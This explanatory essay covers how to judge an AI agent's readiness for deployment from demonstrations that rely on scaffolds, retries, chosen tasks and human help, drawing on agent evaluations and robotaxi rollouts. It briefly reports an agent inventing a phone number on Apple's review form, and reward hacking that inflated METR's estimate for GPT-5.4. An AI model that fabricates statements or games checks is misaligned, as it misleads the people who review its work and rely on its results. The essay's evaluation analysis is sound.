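# Judging whether an AI system is ready for deployment from heavily supported demonstrations

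## What a supported demonstration is and what readiness means

A supported demonstration is one in which something besides the trained model helps an AI system succeed. The help may come from software around the model, a large computing budget, tasks that suit the system, tidy inputs, or a person who steps in when a run goes wrong. Every demonstration of an AI agent (a system that works through a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings) includes some such help, since a model on its own can only turn input into output. Developers, buyers and regulators nonetheless rely on these demonstrations to judge *readiness*. A system is ready when it meets stated performance and safety targets in the conditions of its intended use, with only the support it will have there.

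### The parts of a demonstration

One well-documented run illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent produced a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

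The *model* is the trained network, without the software and people around it. In this run it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software that lets a model act: prompts, tools, memory, control loop, retries and automatic checks. Kapoor and colleagues chose OpenClaw, a scaffold that can operate a browser and keep a task going for days. The *system* is the model together with its scaffold and whatever else the developer deploys with it. A company that sold Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw as an app-publishing service would be selling a system. Anthropic notes in its engineering guidance that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

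Whether a model shows an ability at all can depend on its harness. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model that never finishes a long task in a bare harness may complete it once the harness tracks progress and retries failed steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps relevant context available as a run grows longer.

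*Support*, the broadest of these terms, covers everything outside the model that helps a run succeed: scaffold, budget, chosen tasks, arranged conditions and human help. Before the App Store run, the researchers spent roughly eight person-hours setting up a virtual machine, logging and accounts, and they used two dry runs to find and fix faults in the setup. They also let the agent spend about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking Apple's review queue. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off at the higher budget.

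An *intervention* is any act by a person during a run that changes what the system does or lets it continue. Kapoor and colleagues counted five interventions, one of them after the agent lost track of credentials it already had and asked for help. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. For example, the researchers told their agent that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, because an agent reluctant to ask for help might have stalled before showing its full ability. Elicitation is defined by its purpose, and it overlaps with support in practice because much of the support in a demonstration serves that purpose.

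*Staged deployment* is release in steps, each with more exposure or less support than the one before. For example, under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major defense program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has gone through initial operational testing.

### Three questions that one good run can blur

A person who watches an agent succeed may believe that the system can do the task, that it usually does, and that it would do it at work next month. These beliefs answer separate questions: whether the system can ever do the task, how often it does so under stated conditions, and whether people can rely on it with the support it will have in use.

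A single success is enough to show that a task is possible, and help along the way barely weakens that conclusion as long as the helpers did not do the task themselves. Kapoor and colleagues defend heavily supported runs for this reason. What an agent can do today only in favorable conditions may soon be widespread, and institutions need time to prepare. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. They also concede that success in favorable conditions is an upper bound and does not establish how reliable the agent is in practice. Failure is weaker evidence than success here. If a larger budget or a better harness would have changed the outcome, the failure reflects the setup rather than the agent's ability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with budget.

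Measuring how often a system succeeds requires repeated runs and a record of the conditions. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of independent attempts at a task. A presenter who shows the best of five attempts has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of having a success to show, but a customer who needs all five attempts to work has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting that from the same system.

An average success rate also hides how failures are spread across tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring this with outcome consistency. The evaluator runs each task several times, computes (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the results over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so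 *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The other succeeds half the time on every task, so *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. A company could give human staff the tasks that the first agent always fails, but it would have no way to sort the second agent's tasks in advance.

Showing that a system is ready takes more than a success rate, because a rate measured in a test holds in deployment only as far as the conditions and support stay the same. Some of the effect of changed conditions can be measured. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with tool timeouts, reordered data fields, or reworded instructions, then divide the new success rate by the original one. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

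The severity of failures also matters. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average. In a mild case from the App Store run, the agent made up a phone number when Apple's review form asked for one, and Apple approved the app. The run was a success by its outcome, but a company that forbids false statements in its filings would have to count it as a violation.

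Published evaluations often leave readiness aside for good reason. The OpenAI playbook sorts evaluation claims into three groups, none of which concerns readiness: what a system can do under strong elicitation, how systems compare under a shared setup, and how well safeguards hold up against attack. The playbook focuses mainly on critical capabilities and the protections around them, so it makes sense to look for the strongest credible performance. Such a result isn't designed to forecast how a system will perform in everyday service.

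### Support that ships with the product and support that does not

It is still fair to give a system support. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare agent evaluation to motor racing. A test bench can compare engines under set loads, while a lap time reflects the car, the driver, the tires and the strategy. Both are valid measurements, but nobody can credit a faster lap to the engine alone. Similarly, better memory management or a better planning routine is a legitimate advance in an agent system, even though it proves nothing about the model. They argue that the thing under test for an agent in production is the combination of model, instructions, tools, state management and recovery logic.

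Judging readiness requires separating support that ships with the product from *test-only support*, which is present in the demonstration but will be absent from the deployed product. This distinction differs from the one that mostly concerns Zhu and colleagues, between a model and the software around it. The system includes support that ships, which an evaluator should leave switched on, but excludes test-only support, however ordinary it looks.

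The two boundaries are different. Part of a scaffold may be test-only, for example when a developer allows twenty retries in the demonstration and three in the product. A person may count as shipped support if the service's operator will keep employing enough people in that role for as long as the system runs. American law on weapons testing works this way. Under the same section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the contractor's employees may take part in the operational test of a major system only to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to help operate, maintain or support it in combat.

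Where the boundary falls also affects how an evaluator should count interventions. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of their five interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, including a crash of OpenClaw itself, and only one to a shortcoming of the agent. They acknowledge that classifying the crash was a judgment call. Their count is sensible for assessing what an agent can do. A company that meant to run the same system unattended would need to account for all five, because Apple's two-factor dialogs would stop the product just as they stopped the demonstration. The company could employ someone to deal with the dialogs, and that person would then be part of the system. Otherwise, it would have to find a way of working that avoids them.

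### Three practices from automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles have had to judge readiness for longer than makers of AI agents, and with more at stake on each run. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring performance after deployment. Three practices from this field are useful for judging other AI systems.

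Saying that a car drives itself means very little without saying on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written set of such conditions in which a system is designed to work. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for how developers write an ODD.

A vehicle can also cause harm when every part is working, as when an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's limits when nothing in it is broken. Engineers following the standard look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a limitation into hazardous behavior.

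A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition is close to the one in the vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023) from BSI, the British standards body. For a vehicle, the argument connects test results, design documents and incident records, which are not enough on their own to justify allowing it on the road.

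### An invented example: the claims agent

In this invented example, an insurance company is considering buying an agent that handles claims. The agent reads a claim and its supporting documents, compares them with the customer's policy, decides what the company should pay, and closes the case. The vendor demonstrates the agent on 200 cases, and it closes 188 (94%) correctly.

The agent has three kinds of help. The vendor's staff have prepared the documents by hand, so every page is clean and legible. An automatic checker reviews the agent's decisions before a case closes. An operator watches the run and steps in on 40 of the 200 cases. The product will keep the checker but not the prepared documents or the operator.

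| Part of the invented demonstration | Kind of support | In the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker | Scaffold | Yes |
| Clean, hand-prepared documents | Arranged conditions | No |
| Operator who steps in on 40 cases | Human help | No |

The vendor's 94% figure is accurate, since 188 cases did close correctly, and it is fairly good evidence that such an agent could handle claims under some conditions. But the insurer has to decide whether the product is ready for its own customers, who will send crumpled receipts and half-completed forms, with no operator watching when the agent misreads one. It therefore needs to know how well the 94% predicts the agent's performance under those conditions.

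## How support misleads a judgment of readiness

Support makes a system look more ready than it is when viewers can't tell how much of its success depends on help it won't have once deployed. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A helper may correct a mistake, or a developer may pick sensible tasks and show the best run, and viewers then tend to credit the system with the result.

### Failures that a helper repairs

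A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so a helper who fixes small errors can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a helper catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors. A step ruins the run only if the agent errs and the helper misses the error, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The chance that the whole run succeeds is therefore

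(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task 36% of the time on its own. With a helper who catches nine errors in ten, it will complete the task 90% of the time. The ratio between the two success rates grows with the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Success without help | Success when a helper catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
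| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

Very little help is enough to produce this effect. An agent with a 2% error rate per step makes one error on average in a 50-step run, so a viewer might see one brief correction per run and consider it unimportant.

A buyer can't tell how good the agent is from finished runs alone, either. An agent that gets 99.8% of its steps right will also complete 90% of 50-step tasks, without help. Its results look the same as those of the agent that errs ten times as often and has a helper. Without the helper, the second agent would complete 36% of the tasks.

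The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally hard, that every uncaught error is fatal, and that a caught error does no lasting damage. Real agents often do better alone than these assumptions imply, because some fix their own mistakes and because errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may go wrong repeatedly in that run and not at all in others. But a correction may also come too late to undo the harm. The 36% therefore illustrates how steep the drop can be, and only a trial without the helper would show the real figure.

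A record of interventions gives a range for how often the agent would have succeeded alone. In the invented claims example, the operator stepped in on 40 of 200 cases, and the agent closed 188 correctly. If the operator's help was never needed, the agent would have closed the same 188 (94%) alone. If all 40 of those cases ended well only because of the operator, it would have closed 148 (74%). This range assumes that the operator never made a case worse, and it doesn't account for any help from the hand-prepared documents. Without the count of interventions, the insurer couldn't calculate the lower figure. In their survey of long, realistic agent tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded.

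### Retries and imperfect checkers

Software can repair failures too, usually by checking a result and retrying if it looks wrong. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts and a perfect checker allows it up to three tries per task, it will succeed on 94% of tasks (1 − 0.4³).

Real checkers let some failures through. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.6 chance of a correct result, a 0.1 chance of a wrong result that the checker accepts (0.4 × 0.25), and a 0.3 chance of a rejection. The agent tries again only after a rejection. Over three attempts, it has a 0.6 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²), or 0.83, chance of ending with a correct result and a 0.1 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²), or 0.14, chance of ending with a wrong result that the checker accepts. In the remaining 3% of cases, the checker rejects all three attempts.

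More attempts wouldn't solve this problem. Each round adds correct and wrong results in the same ratio of six to one, so one accepted result in seven is wrong however many attempts the agent gets. With a single attempt, the checker would reject 30 cases in 100, and a company could pass those to its staff. With three attempts, only 3 cases in 100 would reach the staff, and a vendor who counted completed tasks could report 97%, but the number of wrong results that go out unnoticed would rise from 10 to 14.

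These figures also assume that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest would gain nothing from retries, even with a perfect checker. The imperfect checker would have three chances to accept a wrong result on each task the agent can't do. If it judged each attempt independently, it would accept a wrong result on 23% of all tasks (0.4 × (1 − 0.75³)).

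Imperfect checkers are a practical problem in AI evaluation. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, uses automatic tests to decide whether a repair works, but Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass. The organization METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

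Even when a checker ships with the product, as in the claims example, someone else has to decide which results in a test were correct.

### Tasks, conditions and runs chosen to suit

A developer can also raise a success rate by choosing tidy inputs, without intervening in the run. Suppose an agent handles 95% of tidy inputs correctly and 60% of messy ones. A demonstration that uses only tidy inputs will show a success rate of about 95%. If half of the customer's inputs are messy, the customer will get about 78%, even though the demonstration's figure was accurate for the inputs it used.

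Test designers may introduce this kind of bias just by trying to be rigorous. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark needs precisely specified tasks, and that developers can optimize for such tasks. Precise specification also excludes much of the mess of real work, such as vague requests and unexpected situations.

Tuning can have a similar effect. If a developer adjusts prompts and tools until an agent does well on 50 tasks, and then reports its score on the same tasks, they have partly fitted the scaffold to the test. In an early account of its methods, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that elicitation can overestimate a model's capabilities in this way. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual remedy in machine learning, which is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another. Doing so removes the effect of tuning to particular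 tasks, but it doesn't help if both sets are tidier than the product's actual work.

Choosing among finished runs weakens the evidence even more. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether an agent succeeds 90% of the time or 20%. If the vendor announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that result is 4.5 times as likely from the good agent as from the poor one (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Now suppose the vendor makes ten attempts and shows one that worked. The good agent will almost certainly produce at least one success, but the poor one will too 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A success is now only 1.1 times as likely from the good agent, so the buyer learns almost nothing about which agent is on offer. The video may look the same in both cases, so the vendor needs to report the number of attempts with it.

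### Crediting the performer with what the situation did

Even viewers who know about the support may not discount for it enough. Research suggests that people judging one another often attribute too much of what they see to the performer's character or ability and too little to the situation. Psychologists call this tendency the *correspondence bias*, or the fundamental attribution error.

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) demonstrated the bias with a quiz. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants, with 24 pairs in the main condition of their first experiment. Each questioner wrote ten difficult general-knowledge questions, and the contestants answered about four of them correctly (Russell, 1992, *The Correspondence Bias*). The questioners had an obvious advantage because they could limit their questions to things they knew. The contestants still rated the questioners'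 general knowledge well above average and their own well below. In a second experiment, observers thought the contestants were average and the questioners exceptional. The questioners, who knew how they had picked their questions, rated both themselves and the contestants as average.

A developer who picks the tasks for a demonstration has much the same advantage as a questioner, since the tasks may never expose gaps in the agent's ability. But the quiz experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The observers could not know how an average student would do on those questions, so they could reasonably infer something from what they saw. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, replicated the result but suggested that contestants were being modest. Modesty could explain why contestants gave themselves low ratings, but it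 fits less well with the observers' ratings, since observers were judging other people.

Later versions of the quiz suggest that it matters when people learn about the advantage. Russell describes an experiment by Davies (1985) in which the experimenter supplied the questions. Participants who knew this before the quiz didn't overrate the questioner, while those who found out afterward still overrated the questioner, but by less. Hui and Ip (1989) found that telling participants afterward made no difference. If demonstrations of AI work the same way, a list of interventions at the end of a video will do less good than one at the beginning.

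Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, ran a fairer test by giving people the information they needed to correct for the situation. They asked 23 admissions staff at a selective university to assess nine fictional applicants. They gave the staff each applicant's grade average and the average at the applicant's college, and told them that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. The staff admitted 72% of the applicants from colleges with generous grading and 12% of those from colleges with strict grading, although both groups had done equally well relative to their classmates. Applicants with above-average grades at a strict college were slightly less likely to be admitted (26%) than those with below-average grades at a generous one (30%).

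Swift and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When 129 executives rated airport managers for promotion, they favored managers whose airports had run punctually before those managers arrived. In an online game, 156 people bet on contestants who had guessed strangers' weights. The researchers had randomly assigned half of the contestants to lenient scoring, which counted a guess as right if it came within 30 pounds, and held the other half to 4 pounds. The bettors knew this and could see every guess, but 81% of their picks were contestants with lenient scoring. The mistake made little difference in that game, because their picks went on to get 3.56 answers out of ten right, against 3.67 for the three most accurate contestants.

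Four American business schools also favored applicants from colleges with generous grading in real admissions decisions. Applicants from a college whose average grade was only 0.17 points higher were 31% more likely to be waitlisted rather than rejected, or admitted rather than waitlisted. Swift and colleagues concede that admissions offices may not have known the averages, and that colleges with generous grading may also have real strengths that the data didn't capture, so their controlled studies are better evidence.

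*Ability or luck*, a 2023 systematic review, found only partial support for the supposed consensus that people make systematic errors in explaining success, and concluded that context matters a great deal. Neither the quiz experiment nor *Inflated Applicants* tested AI demonstrations, and people might allow for the support more or less when judging a machine.

### Generalizing from what an AI system gets right

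Studies of how people judge AI deal with a related problem: having seen a system do one thing, what else do they expect it to do? Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, treat this as part of how well a model works in practice. They write a model's performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of its use that consists of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but in use people choose questions according to what they think the model can do. A model that scores higher on the benchmark can therefore do worse in use.

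Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. One can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it succeed and assumes it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get 67% right, while the weaker model gets 100% because it is given only arithmetic.

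To find out how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. In a statistical model fitted to the responses, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If wrong answers do more to change people's minds, a helper who fixes errors off camera removes the evidence that viewers would have learned most from.

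The researchers then compared these expectations with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When the scoring represented a cautious user who would rely on a model only if 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. That gap is small and based on simulated human beliefs, and all eight models are now far out of date. The ranking matters less than the reason for it, which is that a capable model can lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer.

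Other experiments suggest that people generalize too broadly from what they have seen an AI system do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants completed an average of 30 trials each. They carried their impression of an AI system from one task to unrelated ones, and they delegated more when they believed the system was accurate. They also revised their beliefs less than the evidence warranted, so a good first impression could outlast several later failures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

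People may also judge an AI system by human standards of difficulty, expecting a system that succeeds on a hard task to succeed on an easy one, but the evidence for this is less clear. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) in which people did this. But in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, and then chose whether to rely on it. Some saw errors on easy tasks and others saw them on hard ones, and the researchers found no consistent effect of this difference.

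None of these experiments involved a hidden helper or showed only the best run, so applying them to demonstrations takes some inference. In the hypothetical claims example, the insurer might watch the agent interpret a complicated policy and assume it can read a crumpled receipt.

### When too little support is the mistake

An evaluator who asks whether a model could do something dangerous has to worry about the opposite error, underestimating the model. If the model fails because its budget was small or its harness was poor, the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Users with more money or better software may then find it after release.

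The AISI budget test from the previous section shows how large this error can be. The test used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which an agent attempts a long series of hacking tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed the gain of up to 59% from raising the budget to 100 million.

The harness can hide an ability in the same way. A run on a cyber range may last so long that the model loses track of what it has already found, so testing GPT-5.5 without compaction would have understated its ability.

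Showing the best of many attempts misleads a buyer, but it can be the right approach when evaluating whether a model can do harm. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in twenty attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A 5% success rate would be useless to most businesses, but someone who needs only one success, and can recognize it, would pay about $1,000 for it on average. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

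Even strong elicitation may not reveal everything a model can do. AISI uses methods including prompt engineering, further training and scaffolding, but wrote that it was a long way from claiming to reach the ceiling of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Support can also inflate an estimate of that ceiling if a person does the hard part of the task, the developer has tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, or a checker accepts failures, as METR's revised estimate for GPT-5.4 illustrates.

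The difference between token budgets in the AISI test could mislead a buyer in the opposite direction. If a vendor demonstrated a system with 100 million tokens but sold it with 10 million, and the full 59% gain applied, customers would get 37% less performance than they had seen demonstrated (0.59 ÷ 1.59).

A setup that suits finding a capability ceiling can therefore be wrong for judging readiness. Suppose fraud investigators at the insurer in the invented example want to know whether the model behind the claims agent could help criminals produce convincing false claims. They should give it clean documents, a skilled operator and plenty of retries, because criminals could arrange all of these. Their colleagues deciding whether to buy the agent should test it on ordinary customers' paperwork, with the automatic checker running and no operator.

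## What robotaxi rollouts show about human support

Robotaxi companies have been withdrawing human help from their vehicles for years, in steps that outsiders can partly observe. The best-known helper is the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. A robotaxi also relies on remote staff, crews who recover stuck cars, and streets the company chose because the car can handle them. Most of this support remains after the safety driver is gone, so an empty driver's seat is weaker evidence of a car's independence than it seems.

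### The usual stages

A robotaxi program usually begins on a closed course and then moves to public roads with a safety driver. Later the car drives with nobody behind the wheel, at first empty or carrying employees. The company then opens rides to the public and expands the service area.

| Stage | Support that goes away | Support that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | None yet | Staged traffic, staff on site, often a safety driver |
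| Public roads with a safety driver | Staged traffic | Safety driver, remote staff, chosen streets |
| Empty driver's seat, with employees or nobody aboard | Safety driver | Remote staff, recovery crews, chosen streets, passengers who know the system |
| Public rides | Hand-picked passengers | Remote staff, recovery crews, chosen streets |
| Wider service area | Familiar streets | Remote staff, recovery crews |

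Nuro, which makes self-driving software, is taking the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV, through these stages for Uber. Vimal (2026) reports in *Lucid, Nuro and Uber advance robotaxi testing toward 2026 launch* that road tests with a safety driver began in December 2025 and that the partners then expected to launch in 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that test rides in the San Francisco Bay Area followed in April, but only for Uber employees and still with a safety driver. Before Nuro removed the driver on public roads, it also ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas. Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that the closed-course tests covered encounters with pedestrians and violations of right of way.

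On November 24, 2026, the partners announced that they had begun testing on public roads with the driver's seat empty. The tests involve more than 100 cars in four Bay Area cities (Kothari, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*). Employees will take the first driverless rides, and the public launch has slipped to early 2027. In Houston, the partners still have safety operators behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), so any description of the Gravity as driverless needs to specify the place and date.

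Kothari reports that the Gravitys in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those in the earlier supervised phase, so the supervised miles came from a somewhat different vehicle.

California's permits still required a safety driver whenever Nuro's cars carried passengers. The cars could run without one only when empty, and Nuro could not yet charge for rides, according to EVMagz. Electrek reports that the driverless permit covered two counties, day and night, at speeds up to 45 mph. Safety drivers also do small jobs besides driving. In GeekRadar's example, a car stops for a pedestrian the passenger can't see. A safety driver could explain the delay, but without one, the car needs a screen to explain it and a button for contacting support.

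Tesla's rollout in Austin, Texas, is harder to date. The company told the U.S. Senate in March 2026 that it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" there since June 2025, although at first its own employees rode in the cars as safety monitors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the end of in-car monitors in January 2026. Signs that the whole Austin service had gone driverless appeared only seven months later, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*, cited evidence from the founder of a website that tracks robotaxi rides. Bonk (2026) was similarly tentative in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. For much of the year, the public could not tell from Tesla's description how many of the cars had a monitor inside.

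On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, as James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. "Unsupervised" means that no safety monitor was in the car, but Tesla also employs remote staff who could still have helped.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives a driverless car information or advice from a distance. In *remote driving*, or teleoperation, a person controls the steering, brakes or accelerator over a network. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, follows a 2023 industry guideline that makes this distinction, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Under the guideline, the remote assistant may offer advice, but the automated system works out how to act on it safely and remains responsible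 for the maneuver.

Motional's letter to the Senate describes a typical remote-help session. A car encounters unusual traffic controls near a pickup point, stops, and sends the remote center a view of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and goes ahead only if it finds the path clear. If remote help can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

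At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, agents' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents wait in a pool and return to it after answering a request, rather than watching particular cars.

Tesla also allows limited remote driving. According to Tesla's letter, an operator may take direct control as a last resort if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

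Advice can still replace an ability that the car lacks. A car that stops at an unusual road closure and waits for a person to suggest a way around has shown that it can recognize trouble and follow a suggestion, but not that it could have found the way around alone. Relying on this help may be acceptable in a robotaxi service that will always employ remote staff.

### How often people help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

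The companies gave different reasons for not publishing how often their cars get human help. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves and that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it had little to do with how well the car drives, because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. These are fair objections to ranking companies by the rate alone, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, since a company could define a session, count the sessions in which advice changed what the car did, and report the trend.

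Motional did share one figure, the proportion of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. This is probably real progress on obstacles, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, total interactions have fallen. For example, suppose the company had 100 interactions per 10,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a 6% share for obstacles today would mean fewer than 11 interactions in total, but if the others grew to 94, the total would still be 100.

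Markey's office also asked about delay. Average one-way transmission times ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those in the Philippines. Motional reported 300 from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

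Transmission is the smaller part of the delay when a car requests advice. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 feet during a transmission delay of 300 milliseconds. Waymo says a request and its answer take "a matter of seconds" altogether, and in three seconds the car would cover 132 feet. Advice this slow can't prevent a collision, so the car has to remain safe while it waits. Aurora requires its trucks to be able to carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, even if they get no answer.

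According to figures Waymo has published, in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent (3,000 ÷ 70). Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week (70 × 168), so the fleet drives roughly 340 miles per agent-hour.

There are too few agents for someone to be secretly driving each car. The 3,000 vehicles are not all moving at once, but together they drive four million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles every hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 for each agent, which is far more than one person could drive at the same time.

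But the ratios don't give the rate of help, because that also depends on how long a session takes and how much of their time agents spend idle:

| Agent time per session | Share of time agents are busy | Miles between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90% | About 1 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | About 6 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | About 113 |

All three rows fit Waymo's published figures, although they differ by a factor of about 100. Even the true number of sessions would need interpretation, because some of the 70 agents deal with collisions, police and towing, and some sessions concern a dirty seat. Waymo also says its cars sometimes request help when they could confidently proceed without it. An evaluator would need to know how many sessions changed the car's plan and how many of those trips would have failed otherwise.

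### When the advice is wrong

Human help can also introduce mistakes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus that was loading students, according to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators reported that an error in remote assistance had allowed the pass (School Bus Fleet, 2026). According to Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote operator a question about whether the bus's signals were active, the operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

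All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is most convincing when a car can check the advice against its own sensors. Waymo describes a case in which an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. In the school bus case, the car asked the operator whether a signal was active because it was unsure, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

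In this case the car would have done better without help, provided that it stayed where it was. An evaluator comparing supported and unsupported runs should therefore expect support to make some runs worse. The earlier range for the hypothetical claims agent didn't account for this, so without the operator the agent might do better than the upper figure of 94%.

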